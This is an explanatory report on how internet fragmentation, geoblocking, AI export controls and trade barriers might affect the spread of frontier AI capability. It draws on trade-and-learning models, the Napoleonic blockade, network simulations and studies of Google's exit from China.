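# Would network fragmentation slow or speed the spread of frontier AI capability?

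## What is being cut off, and what does it mean for AI capability to spread?

Network fragmentation is the division of the internet and its services into national or regional zones through laws, blocking, or companies' refusal to serve some customers. China has filtered foreign websites at its borders since about 2000, and Iran and Russia have built their own controls. Similar restrictions spread to AI after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Regulators have ordered chatbots off the market, and AI companies have turned customers away because of their location or ownership. In 2026 the United States put two AI models under export control, and China drafted its own export controls.

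Frontier capability means what the most capable AI models of a given date can do, and diffusion means the spread of a capability from those who have it first to other producers and users. A restriction can change either one, or neither. Suppose a government bans a foreign chatbot. The country's own companies may then build worse models than they otherwise would have, or better ones, because they have the home market to themselves. Its people may use AI less, or they may switch apps within a week, in which case the ban does little except move customers from one company to another.

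### How people reach a model

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT physically consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the computers that run it. What a government or company can cut off depends mostly on whose computers hold the file.

A chatbot runs on its maker's servers. The user types into a website or app, the text travels to those servers, and an answer comes back. This requires an open network path, an account and often a payment card, and access can be blocked at each of them. A government can filter the web address or tell app stores to drop the app. The maker can refuse service based on the user's apparent location, which is called geoblocking. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, anyone who connects from an unsupported country risks losing their account, and using a payment method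 from outside the supported list is enough to be shut out. A VPN, software that routes a person's traffic through another country, changes the apparent location. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in September 2025 that some people in China use VPNs to reach ChatGPT and Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic.

An API is an interface through which other software uses a model running on its maker's servers. The user may be a coding tool or a customer-service program, rather than a person, sending thousands of requests a day. Cutting off an API therefore cuts off every product built on it. APIs are also harder to police. An unofficial reseller can buy access in a country the maker serves and sell it in one it doesn't. A rival can collect the model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported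 regions* (2025) reports that firms from China and other unsupported regions kept getting access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere, and that they could use it for distillation. Anthropic responded by refusing any company more than half owned from such a region, wherever it operates. This goes beyond geoblocking because it depends on ownership rather than location.

Open-weight models spread differently because the maker publishes the parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can download them and run the model, without an account or further contact with the maker. A ban on the maker's app doesn't affect these copies, and the maker can't take them back. A government can still stop its companies from publishing the next model, or withhold the chips needed to run it.

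The need for enough hardware does limit who can run a model, though. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models with more than 2 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model that size needs about two terabytes of memory. No ordinary laptop has that much, so most people who use such a model run it on a company's servers. Those servers can belong to any company in any country that has the machines.

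### Who does the blocking

An import-side restriction is a block imposed by the country where the users are, such as a firewall or an app ban. A supply-side restriction is a refusal by the model's maker, or its government, to serve certain countries or people. In *A New Chapter in Internet Fragmentation*, Fidler (2025) argues that the usual view of fragmentation, as governments such as China's, Iran's and Russia's tightening control over their own digital borders, is too narrow because states increasingly use fragmentation to project power abroad through export controls and sanctions. Fidler also includes cut undersea cables and regions that investors pass over, but these affect whether people can get online much more than which AI models they may use once connected.

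Data localization, a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country, is also an import-side restriction, but a milder one because the foreign maker may stay if it pays for local servers.

Both sides can restrict access at once. ChatGPT is unavailable in China because the firewall filters it and because OpenAI doesn't serve the country, which is missing from its list of supported places. Lifting only one restriction would change little for an ordinary user, and researchers can't use Chinese usage data to separate the effects of the two.

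The 2023 interruption of ChatGPT in Italy was a different kind of mixture, combining a regulator's order with a company's decision. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) describes a March 30 order limiting OpenAI's processing of Italian users' personal data. OpenAI itself then closed ChatGPT to visitors from Italy. The regulator offered to lift the order if OpenAI met its demands by April 30, including more transparency and a legal basis for training on people's data (Garante, *ChatGPT*, 2023). *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) reported the service's return on April 28.

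| Date | Restriction | Side | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since about 2000 | China's firewall filters foreign websites and apps at the border | Import | Foreign chatbots and APIs |
| March 31 to April 28, 2023 | Italy's privacy regulator halts the processing of Italian users' data by ChatGPT | Import, carried out by the supplier | Chatbot |
| July 2024 | OpenAI begins to block API traffic from countries it doesn't support, China among them | Supply | API (its chatbot was already closed there) |
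| From January 2025 | Several governments ban or limit the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek | Import | Chatbot, not the weights |
| September 4, 2025 | Anthropic refuses companies more than 50% owned from unsupported regions | Supply | Chatbot and API |
| June 12 to July 1, 2026 | US export directive on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Supply | The models and all access to them |
| October 16, 2026 | China publishes draft export controls on 23 AI technologies | Supply | Restricted models deployed abroad, not chatbots or APIs |

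The bans on DeepSeek varied widely. In early 2025, Italy's regulator ordered a block on the chatbot, South Korea stopped new downloads for about two months, and Australia only removed it from government devices. None of these measures restricted the underlying model, DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone could download.

The American and Chinese export measures of 2026 treat access to AI models differently. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the American directive of June put access to a model, as well as the model itself, under export control for the first time. China's draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but excludes access through websites, apps and APIs, along with technology already public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports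 amid US rivalry* (2026).

### Three things to measure

The pace of the frontier is how fast the best model in the world improves. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), plots the highest score that any publicly available proprietary model had reached by each date, on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. In Raschka's figures, the highest score was between 323 and 337 points on June 9, 2026, and 368 on December 3. If a restriction slowed the frontier, the highest score would rise more slowly for everybody, including the country that imposed it.

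Capability lag is the time between a capability first appearing anywhere and becoming available in a given country's models, or to its users. Raschka measures a version of it by finding when a proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newer model, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, so the lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days, because the lag grows daily until the next open-weight release. Measuring only on release days therefore understates the typical lag. Raschka's measure also starts from the proprietary model's public release, and he notes that a laboratory may have reached the same score earlier with a private model.

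Producers and users can have different lags. A country with no significant AI laboratory is far behind as a producer, but its people have no lag as users if they can open the newest American chatbot on the day it comes out. In June 2026 the users' lag jumped overnight, while the producers' lag did not change. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the US order barred foreigners from the two models, and that the company shut them off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check nationality in real time.

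The broadest estimate of the share of people using AI is Microsoft's "AI user share", which *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (Microsoft, 2026) defines as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The world figure was 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 70.1%, and the United States stood at 31.3%. The estimate is based on anonymized usage data from Microsoft's own products. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, adjusts the data for device access and mobile use and covers 147 economies.

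The share of working-age adults who use generative AI is a good measure of its spread, but it has two gaps for anyone studying blocks. It counts someone who asked one question in three months the same as a programmer who works with AI all day, whether the model they used was the world's best or two years old. Coverage is also limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), and those are some of the places where blocking is heaviest.

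Market share, the division of existing use among competing products, can change while all of these stay the same, though it is easy to mistake for any of them. Suppose 3 million of a country's 10 million people aged 15 to 64 use a chatbot, 2.4 million a foreign one and 600,000 a domestic one. Both are free, and both run models that match the world's best model of four months ago. If the government bans the foreign app and all 2.4 million people switch to the domestic one, the foreign company's market share falls from 80% to zero and the domestic company's rises from 20% to 100%. AI user share stays at 30%. The frontier, which a laboratory in another country sets, does not move, and the country's laboratories and users remain four months behind it.

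Small changes to the example would change this result. If the foreign app had run the newest model, the ban would have moved 2.4 million people from no lag to a four-month lag, with user share still at 30%. If a quarter of them had stopped using AI instead of switching, user share would have dropped to 24%. If the domestic company spent its new income on research, the laboratories' lag might shrink over the next year or two. The market-share figures would look much the same in all these cases, so they are weak evidence of how the ban affects the spread of AI capability.

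### Telling the effect of a block from everything else

Real bans are harder to interpret than hypothetical ones, because countries differ in ways unrelated to blocking. Microsoft estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South, and attributes the gap to electricity, internet connections and digital skills. Such factors may also explain much of the difference in use between a country that blocks ChatGPT and one that doesn't.

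Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, which are outside events that change conditions for some people and not others. Comparing the two groups lets them estimate the event's effect without running a trial. Italy's block is a good candidate because it came suddenly, it applied only in Italy, and the regulator imposed it for privacy-law reasons unrelated to how Italian workers were doing.

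The usual tool for such an event is a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. In a made-up example, Italian programmers finished 50 tasks a week in March 2023 and 47 in April, after the block, while French programmers went from 60 to 63. From the Italian figures alone, the block seems to have reduced output by 3 tasks a week. But the Italians would presumably have gained 3 without the block, as the French did, so the estimated effect is (47 − 50) − (63 − 60) = −6 tasks a week.

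The method depends on the assumption that without the block both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers usually check this by seeing whether the two groups changed similarly in earlier months, but the assumption can still fail. Italy has a public holiday on April 25 that France doesn't share, and a careless researcher would attribute the lost workday to the missing chatbot.

The −6 may understate the effect of losing the tool, because some Italian programmers could have kept their access through a VPN. If half of them did and worked as before, an average loss of 6 means a loss of about 12 for those who went without. A policymaker weighing a ban would still need the 6, because it measures the effect of the ban itself, but the 12 would better show what AI is worth at work.

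A four-week block is also too short to show whether domestic rivals would have developed under its protection. China's firewall has lasted long enough, but there is no comparable China without a firewall to measure it against. No such comparison can show how fragmentation affects the pace of the frontier, because the world has only one frontier. Claims about that effect have to rest on theoretical models and argument.

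### Where things stand in December 2026

American companies make the most capable models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the index Raschka uses. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its main index in November, the month Google released Gemini 4 Neon. All three models are closed, meaning the companies keep the weights and sell access.

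The best open-weight models are Chinese. In Artificial Analysis's September index update, the five strongest came from four Chinese companies: Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In early December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind it. Open models trail closed ones by 93 days, by Raschka's count. *Open-weight models*, a running tally by the research group Epoch AI, shows an average lag of four months since January on general ability and six to seven months on cyber capabilities.

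*Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (Luong, 2026), finds that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, that they charge far less than foreign competitors, and that this has sped up the use of Chinese AI around the world. How long they keep publishing weights depends partly on Beijing, whose October draft could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, a size that Kimi K3 already exceeds.

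## Why might cutting links slow the spread of a technology, and why might it speed it?

A block on AI services cuts a country's companies off from technology they could learn from, but leaves them more customers. Economists have studied both effects, mostly with goods such as cotton yarn and electronics. Researchers who study how groups solve problems have raised another possibility, that groups find better solutions when they copy each other less.

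### Ideas that travel with goods

Buera and Oberfield (2020), in *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, modeled trade as a channel for knowledge. Producers in their model improve by combining an idea of their own with an insight from someone who already sells in their country. The productivity of the new method is q = z·q′^β, where z is the producer's own contribution, q′ is the seller's productivity, and β, a number from 0 up to 1, sets how much the insight matters. Producers learn nothing from sellers if β = 0, while at β = 0.5 a seller four times as productive as another inspires methods that are twice as productive on average. Foreign sellers are often the most productive, so a country that shuts them out leaves its producers with worse examples to learn from.

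Buera and Oberfield ran the model on data for 1962 to 2000. The estimated gains from trade were more than twice as large as in the same model without learning, and the model could account for over a third of the productivity growth of China, South Korea and Taiwan.

An incomplete block on trade reduces the flow of ideas by less than it reduces trade. When selling into a country is expensive, only the most productive foreign companies still do it, so the few goods that get in carry better ideas than the average import did before. In the model's equation, the ideas a country draws from a trading partner vary with its share of spending on that partner's goods, raised to the power 1 − β. Suppose β is 0.44, a value that later work fitted to growth data. Halving the share then cuts the ideas by about a third (0.5^0.56 ≈ 0.68), and a partner with 1% of the spending still supplies nearly a fifth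 of the ideas it would supply with 20%. Something similar may hold for AI. A Chinese laboratory needs only some working accounts, perhaps from an unofficial reseller, to see what the newest American model can do and to collect its answers for distillation, and a hundred million ordinary users would add little to that.

Trade barriers don't change long-run growth in this model either. A country that opens up grows faster for a while and ends at a permanently higher level of knowledge. By the same logic, a country that closes falls behind where it would have been and then grows about as fast as before.

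The model ties learning to buying and selling, so it is an imperfect guide to AI. Researchers also learn from published papers, downloaded weights and colleagues who change jobs, and banning a chatbot affects none of these. On the other hand, buying access to a closed AI model may teach less than buying a machine, because the customer can't take the AI model apart.

### A world split in two

Góes and Bekkers (2022), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, extended the model to several industries and simulated a split of the world economy. They sorted ten regions into a Western and an Eastern bloc, mainly by how countries vote at the United Nations, which put India with China and Russia. They raised the cost of trade between the blocs by about 160 percentage points, enough to cut that trade by 98%, and compared the results up to 2040 with a world without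 the split. A milder version added tariffs of 32 percentage points. They set β at 0.44, the value at which the model best reproduced actual growth between 2004 and 2019.

When two economists simulated a split between Western and Eastern blocs, Western regions lost 1% to 8% of their real income and Eastern regions lost 8% to 12%. Most of the difference comes from learning. India lost 1% to 2% from costlier trade and another 7% to 10% because its producers no longer learned from Western suppliers. Moving Latin America from the Western to the Eastern bloc made its losses two to two and a half times as large. Productivity in the West followed almost the same path as it did without the split.

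If AI behaved like this, fragmentation would not affect the frontier but would lengthen everyone else's lag. However, the simulation starts from trade and productivity data for 2014, when the West had most of the methods worth copying. The best open-weight AI models now come from China, so a complete split would hurt Western developers in a way the 2014 data don't reflect. Góes and Bekkers also left out a neutral bloc and the foreign branches of multinational companies, through which much know-how spreads.

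They also modeled a split limited to electronic equipment, which looks more like today's technology restrictions. Income losses fell to between 0.4% and 1.9%, but China's electronics industry lost about as much productivity as it did when all trade stopped. China's other industries hardly suffered. For a question about one technology, the damage inside the industry matters more than the small national loss.

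Airaudo, de Soyres and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trade Fragmentation*, object that most simulations of this kind put countries into clear-cut blocs and often treat the barriers as symmetric. AI restrictions are asymmetric. American developers can download Chinese models, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve China, so ideas can flow freely in one direction and barely at all in the other.

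### What the leaders might lose

Neither model includes the argument AI companies make most often, which is that each market they lose leaves them less to spend on the next training run. A laboratory pays for a training run once and then earns from every customer. If the leading laboratories invest less, the frontier advances more slowly.

Buera and Oberfield give a reason to doubt this. In an appendix, they let producers hire workers for research and found that in the long run each country's research effort does not depend on trade barriers. Barriers make a new idea less profitable by taking away foreign customers and more profitable by keeping foreign rivals out of the home market, and in the model these effects cancel out. Unlike an AI laboratory, though, their producers don't have to raise billions of dollars before the first sale. How much a lost market hurts a laboratory depends on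 whether investors cover the gap and whether it has computing power to spare. A laboratory short of chips can sell the lost customers' computing time to others.

Separated blocs also repeat each other's work. Suppose two blocs each spend $10 billion on AI research, and $4 billion of each budget goes to solving the same problems. Together they spend $20 billion for $16 billion worth of distinct results. Some of this duplication would happen without fragmentation, because competing laboratories in the same city hide their methods from each other, so only the extra duplication is due to cutting links.

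### Countries in between

Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI in a Fragmenting World* that fragmentation slows the diffusion of AI by raising trade costs, restricting flows of technology and data, splitting up digital services, and reducing cross-border investment and collaboration. They note that a small number of economies produce frontier AI, while others benefit by supplying parts of the production chain or by adopting the technology.

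However, they also find that "connector" economies, which keep trade and technology links with several partners, can gain. Some of the business that rival blocs stop doing with each other passes through these economies, which could leave them better off than they would be without fragmentation. Eichengreen and colleagues focus particularly on the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and argue that countries there could become net winners from AI if they cut AI-related trade costs, prepare their workers and institutions, and build some capacity of their own.

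There is evidence for the connector effect outside AI. According to *Connector Economies in a Fragmenting World* (2025), direct investment between geopolitically distant blocs fell by 30% relative to investment within blocs after early 2022, while investment in connector economies held up. In *Comparative Advantage and Openness under Global Fragmentation*, Aizenman, Ito and Saadaoui found in 65 years of data that investment is associated with more growth in countries that trade across the geopolitical spectrum.

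Connectors may have a harder time with AI than with manufacturing. A Gulf or Southeast Asian company can buy machines from one side and sell goods to the other, and its suppliers can't control the machines after delivery. But a model on its maker's servers stays under the maker's control. Anthropic's 2025 rule on ownership closes one of the routes a connector could offer, and the American directive of June 2026 applied to friendly countries too. Connectors are safer relying on open weights, chips already delivered and data centers on their own soil.

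Blocks also explain only part of the gap between rich and poor countries. In *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better access and preparation would narrow the difference, but probably not close it.

### Learning behind a blockade

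Alexander Hamilton and Friedrich List argued that a new industry may need shelter from established foreign competitors until its firms have learned the trade. This infant-industry argument is hard to test because governments choose which industries to protect and usually protect them across the whole country at once. South Korea and Taiwan protected industries and grew very fast, while Latin American countries did the same and stagnated.

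*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2015) uses the Napoleonic Wars as a natural experiment. Britain had mechanized cotton spinning in the late 18th century, and France was far behind. In 1790 France had an estimated 900 spinning jennies, machines that spin several threads at once, against Britain's 18,000. When Napoleon's blockade began, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London. Britain also banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843, a supply-side restriction in this report's terms. The French obtained blueprints through spies and recruited some British engineers, but they lacked workers with practical experience.

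In late 1806 Napoleon closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods, hoping to ruin Britain's economy. British merchants could no longer ship straight across the Channel, so they smuggled goods through places like Gibraltar, Malta and the island of Helgoland. Juhász reconstructed these routes from a shipping newspaper and calculated the distance from London to each French department, counting sea travel as a shorter overland distance because it was cheaper. The average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometers. Northern France became remote from Britain, while the distance to the south changed much less.

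The blockade therefore gave the north more protection than the south, for reasons unrelated to cotton. Juhász used difference-in-differences to compare the growth of spinning capacity in more and less protected departments. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the increase in trade costs added about as much capacity as the average department had when the blockade was ending. The effect outlasted the protection. Each extra spindle that the blockade had given a department by 1812 was associated with about 3 more in 1840 and 5 or 6 more in 1887. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Juhász (2018) found that the more protected areas also had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the 19th century, but not later.

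Comparing regions can exaggerate the national effect, since some of the north's growth may have come at the expense of the south, where spinning declined in the long run. Exports are better evidence that France as a whole became competitive. French cotton exports grew substantially after the wars, in absolute terms and relative to Britain's.

Juhász warned against using her study to justify protection now. In an interview for the American Economic Association (Smith 2018, *Testing the infant-industry argument*), she said that such arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". Companies also move technology and people across borders much more easily today, so a country may be able to catch up without protection. By this reasoning, protection might help a Chinese or French AI laboratory but could hardly speed up the American ones.

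Buera and Oberfield describe a way that protection can slow the spread of technology. In one version of their model, producers learn from the companies that are active in their own country. Foreign competition drives the least productive of these out of business, and producers learn more from those that survive. A government that bans foreign chatbots may therefore keep less productive companies in business, from which others can learn little.

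A rival can learn a great deal from an AI model's answers, whereas nobody can learn to build a spinning machine by buying yarn. The blockade therefore kept out yarn without cutting off much of the knowledge, but an AI ban could cut off both the product and the knowledge. A ban would do the least harm to domestic developers if ordinary users lost the foreign chatbot while engineers quietly kept access to it. China's internet companies are the usual modern example of growth behind a barrier, but rivals can't learn from using a search engine or a social network in this way.

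Protection also hurts users at first. It helped French spinners by making British yarn more expensive, so French weavers had to pay more. AI users would have to wait longer for new capabilities or go without them.

### Groups that copy less

Studies of group problem-solving raise a different possibility, that separation could speed up progress at the frontier itself. Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The network structure of exploration and exploitation*, simulated a population of agents working on the same complicated problem. Each agent copies a contact who has a better solution, and otherwise tinkers with its own. When every agent can see every other, good solutions spread quickly and the group does well in the short run. But soon all the agents hold the same solution, and none are left working on approaches that start badly and end up better. Networks that spread solutions more slowly kept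 more approaches alive and did better in the long run. Over intermediate periods, moderately connected groups performed best.

The review article *Collective minds* describes a 2016 experiment in which Derex and Boyd tested a related idea on people. Groups of six tried to discover virtual compounds at three levels, with the higher levels building on the lower ones. Some groups worked together throughout, while others split into three pairs and swapped members between pairs twice. The split groups reached higher levels, which suggests that the pairs had found different things and could combine them after the swaps.

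Exchange between groups matters as much as separation. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, another review, an intermediate number of links can be best, because with too many links everyone tries the same thing, and with too few nobody can combine what different groups have found. *The origins of human cumulative culture* adds that groups which fragment too far may also lose knowledge they already had. A lasting split between American and Chinese AI would produce varied approaches without the later exchange needed to combine them.

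*Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* describes a simulation in which populations with more links invented fewer different things, and the average payoff was highest at a moderate number of links. However, the highest level of development a population reached always rose as links were added. The frontier is closer to that highest level than to an average payoff, so this result suggests that cutting links would slow the frontier's advance.

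It is hard to say whether AI research has too many links or too few. The agents in the simulations share their solutions freely, but leading laboratories keep most of theirs secret, so the field may already be as divided as is useful, and a border would only divide it further. Chinese laboratories, in contrast, publish their weights every few months, which works a bit like the swaps in Derex and Boyd's experiment. A restriction that left such releases alone could preserve both the variety and the mixing. In any case, an experiment in which six people work on a puzzle for one session is weak evidence about thousands of engineers who all know that larger models tend to work better.

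### Putting the effects into one formula

Most of these arguments fit into a small model with one leader and one follower. It uses the idea of catch-up growth toward a world frontier, which Buera and Oberfield trace at least to Nelson and Phelps in 1966.

Let f be the leader's capability and a the follower's, both on a logarithmic scale, so that a steady rise means capability multiplies by the same factor every year. The leader's capability grows at rate g, and the follower's grows at r + k(f − a), where r is the rate the follower would manage on its own and k measures how quickly it absorbs what the leader already knows. The follower grows faster when the gap is wider because it has more to copy.

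The gap stops changing when both grow at the same pace, so that r + k(f − a) = g. This gives a gap of f − a = (g − r)/k. The leader needs (f − a)/g years to cover that distance, so the follower's steady lag in time is:

lag = (1 − r/g)/k

The formula holds as long as r is smaller than g. A follower whose own research outpaces the leader's will eventually overtake it.

The numbers in the table are made up for illustration. One unit of capability is one year of progress at the leader's starting pace, and k is a rate per year.

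| Case | g | r | k | Steady lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 months |
| A block halves the flow of knowledge | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 months |
| The same block also strengthens the follower's own research | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| No block, but the leader slows down | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 months |

In the third case, the learning effect of protection exactly offsets the loss of foreign ideas, so the lag does not change. Someone who looked only at the lag would conclude that the block had no effect, although the follower now does much more of its own research and copies much less.

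In general, to make up for a halving of k, protection has to halve the follower's shortfall, 1 − r/g. That is easy for a strong follower but nearly impossible for a weak one. A country that could advance at 90% of the leader's pace on its own needs to reach 95%, a rise of less than 6%. A country at 10% needs to reach 55%, more than five times its old pace. This fits Góes and Bekkers's finding that India and the poorer parts of the Eastern bloc lost the most productivity.

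The lag also takes time to settle. In the second case it rises from 6 months to only about 8.4 months after one year and 9.8 after two, so a study soon after a block would miss most of its effect. If a block stopped the flow completely, k would be zero and the lag would keep growing by half a year every year, because the follower would be moving at half the leader's speed.

The lag alone isn't enough to work out k and r. A lag of three months, about what Raschka measures for open-weight models, fits a follower with r/g = 0.5 and k = 2 as well as one with r/g = 0.75 and k = 1. Under a complete cut, the first would fall behind by another six months every year and the second by another three. Estimating k and r separately requires events that changed one and left the other mostly unchanged. Events in which researchers suddenly lost foreign knowledge but kept their funding and customers are useful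 for estimating k. Events in which domestic companies gained a protected market are useful for estimating r, but the evidence has to include what the companies did with the money.

The follower's lag can shrink even when both sides make less progress, because the lag also depends on the leader's pace, g. In the last row of the table, the leader slows by a fifth, perhaps because it has lost revenue, and the follower's lag falls from 6 months to 4.5. After five years, the leader is a year of progress short of where it would have been, and the follower is 0.8 years short. The leader may also learn from the follower, as American developers do when they study Chinese open-weight models. In that case, a cut that lowers k for the follower also lowers g for the leader.

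## Did losing access to foreign knowledge slow Chinese innovation?

Mainland China lost access to Google's search engine in two steps, in 2010 and 2014. Chinese researchers lost a main route to foreign knowledge but kept their jobs, budgets and colleagues. In the leader-and-follower model, k fell while r presumably barely changed. Several research teams have treated these events as natural experiments, and most of their headline estimates of the loss fall between 8% and 30%, depending on whose work they measured and how.

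### Losing Google twice

Google entered China in 2006 and held about 40% of the search market by the end of 2009, against 58% for China's Baidu, according to *Information accessibility and knowledge creation* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024). In January 2010, after a large hacking attack from China, Google decided to stop censoring its Chinese results. In March it began sending Chinese users to its Hong Kong site, which the government soon blocked, and at the end of June it gave up. The loss was therefore partly a supply-side restriction by Google and partly an import-side restriction by the Chinese government. Some people in China kept using Google until June 1, 2014, the date that Zheng and Wang (2020) chose for their study, *Shadow of the great firewall*. From that day, any attempt to reach the search engine or its sister services from China returned an error.

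Just before Google's 2010 exit, the journal *Nature* surveyed nearly 800 Chinese researchers and found that more than 80% used Google to find academic papers. The papers and patent databases stayed online, so researchers who knew exactly where to look lost nothing, but they had difficulty finding things they had not heard of. In an example from the online appendix to *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a search for an American patent number returned pages about the patent on Google and a parcel tracking number on Baidu.

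### What fell

To estimate how Chinese innovation would have fared with Google, each study used a comparison group that had kept Google or had depended on it less. Hussinger and Palladini used economists in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Zheng and Wang used inventors in nearby countries and territories. Kong and colleagues compared companies within China that had cited foreign patents before Google's exit with those that had not. Sun (2024), in *Damocles's Switchboard*, compared Chinese academic fields that rely heavily on earlier literature with fields that rely on it less.

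| Event | Who lost access | Compared with | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 exit | 1,141 economists at mainland universities | 1,004 economists in Taiwan and Hong Kong | 28% fewer publications, 30% fewer citations |
| 2010 exit (dated to 2012 in this version of the test) | Chinese companies that had cited foreign patents | Chinese companies that had not | About 29% fewer patents, 38% fewer citations to them |
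| 2014 block | Inventors in mainland China with US patents | Similar patents from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore | Inventions worth about 8% ($57,000) less |
| 2014 wave of blocking | Chinese researchers in literature-heavy fields | Chinese researchers in other fields | About 10% lower research quality, judged by citations |

Economists are a convenient group to study because they need little besides data and things to read, so a shortage of laboratory equipment can't explain a drop in their output. The 28% decline amounts to about 0.08 papers per person per year, counting a paper with two authors as half a paper for each. The raw averages are similar, with mainland economists publishing 27% less after the exit than before it, while the comparison group's output did not change.

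The company figures come from a robustness check in the appendix, in which Kong and colleagues moved the event to 2012. They are approximate because the method adds one to every count to keep companies with no patents in the sample. The same companies also cited fewer foreign patents after Google left, which supports the idea that they had become less aware of foreign work rather than simply having a few poor years.

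Zheng and Wang measured how far from their own field inventors went for the knowledge behind a patent. They report that this distance shrank significantly after the block, especially in technologies close to science. This complicates the hope that separated groups explore more varied ideas, because although China's inventors may have drifted apart from inventors elsewhere, each was drawing on a narrower range of knowledge.

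Kong and colleagues describe the damage to companies as persistent, whereas the gap between mainland economists and the others narrowed over the following years. Part of that narrowing may be recovery, but a permanent cut in k produces the same pattern in the leader-and-follower model. Halving k from the earlier made-up starting point, with a lag of 6 months, immediately cuts the follower's progress by 25%. Progress is 15% below normal after one year and 9% below after two, although the lag is still growing.

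Paper counts therefore can't show whether researchers are catching up or staying further behind. The age of the work they build on is a better sign. Hussinger and Palladini also found that citations to work less than three years old fell in both groups, but significantly more on the mainland. This is the closest these studies come to measuring a capability lag, and it suggests a longer one.

### Who lost less

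About two thirds of the mainland economists had written with someone abroad. They lost 20% of their publications, compared with 28% for the whole group. If everyone had published at the same rate before the exit, the remaining third lost about 45%. Economists with co-authors abroad could presumably still hear about new papers that they had no way of finding themselves.

The findings on inventors and companies fit this pattern. Zheng and Wang found a smaller effect on inventors with larger collaboration networks, and Kong and colleagues found a larger effect on companies with fewer other sources of foreign information.

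Hussinger and Palladini ranked the economists by citations per paper in 2010. The top quarter lost 39.5% of their publications, twice the loss of the bottom quarter. The best economists probably lost more because they had been reading more foreign work. Working at one of China's elite universities made no difference, although one might expect those universities to have had better access to foreign research.

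However, Hussinger and Palladini found no effect among economists who had published in the top journals. They use this to explain why output fell as early as 2011, which is surprisingly fast for a field with slow peer review. Lesser journals review papers more quickly, so a delay in revising would appear there first. But the finding could also mean that economists at the front of the field, all of whom had foreign co-authors, carried on as before. The sample of about 300 observations is too small to tell which explanation is right.

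So the damage depended on how much a person used foreign material and how hard it was to replace their access to it. This suggests that a national average would be a poor guide to the effect of an AI block. A laboratory with an office abroad, or staff with friends at foreign universities, would probably lose little. A student who mostly uses a chatbot to tidy up essays would also lose little, because nearly any model can do that. An ambitious engineer at a small company with no foreign contacts would lose more, because they need the newest model and have no other way to reach it.

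Evading the firewall restores only some of the lost access. Hussinger and Palladini cite a 2015 survey of 371 people at Tsinghua University, one of China's best, in which only 26% said they could regularly get past the firewall with a VPN, and none of the common methods worked satisfactorily.

### When the restriction reaches the collaborators

In the Google studies, foreign colleagues were a backup source of knowledge. American sanctions on Chinese companies test what happens when a restriction limits contact with such colleagues.

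The main instrument is the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that may receive certain American goods and technology only under license. In *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank working paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found 182 listed Chinese companies in a global patent database. They matched companies added between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted ones in the same sector that had been patenting at a similar rate. After listing, companies filed 9.9% fewer patents than the comparison would predict, or 14.0% fewer when patents were weighted by how often later ones cited them.

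Nearly all of the loss was among companies that had worked with American inventors before. Listed companies without such partners did not cut back, and by some measures they filed more. Cao and colleagues attributed the decline "entirely" to the companies with American partners in the 2024 version of their paper, but "primarily" to them in a January 2025 revision. In the 2024 version, listed companies also seemed to be replacing American partners with inventors from Japan, South Korea and other advanced Asian economies, but the revised estimates no longer show an increase in work with those inventors.

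The same logic explains this result and the Google result, even though people with foreign partners did better in the Google case. Partners helped when the restriction blocked a website, but companies that depended on partners suffered when the restriction applied to the partners themselves. Most of these listings came after 2014, when the companies already lacked access to Google, so American colleagues may have mattered more to them. Neither group of studies measured the combined effect of the two restrictions.

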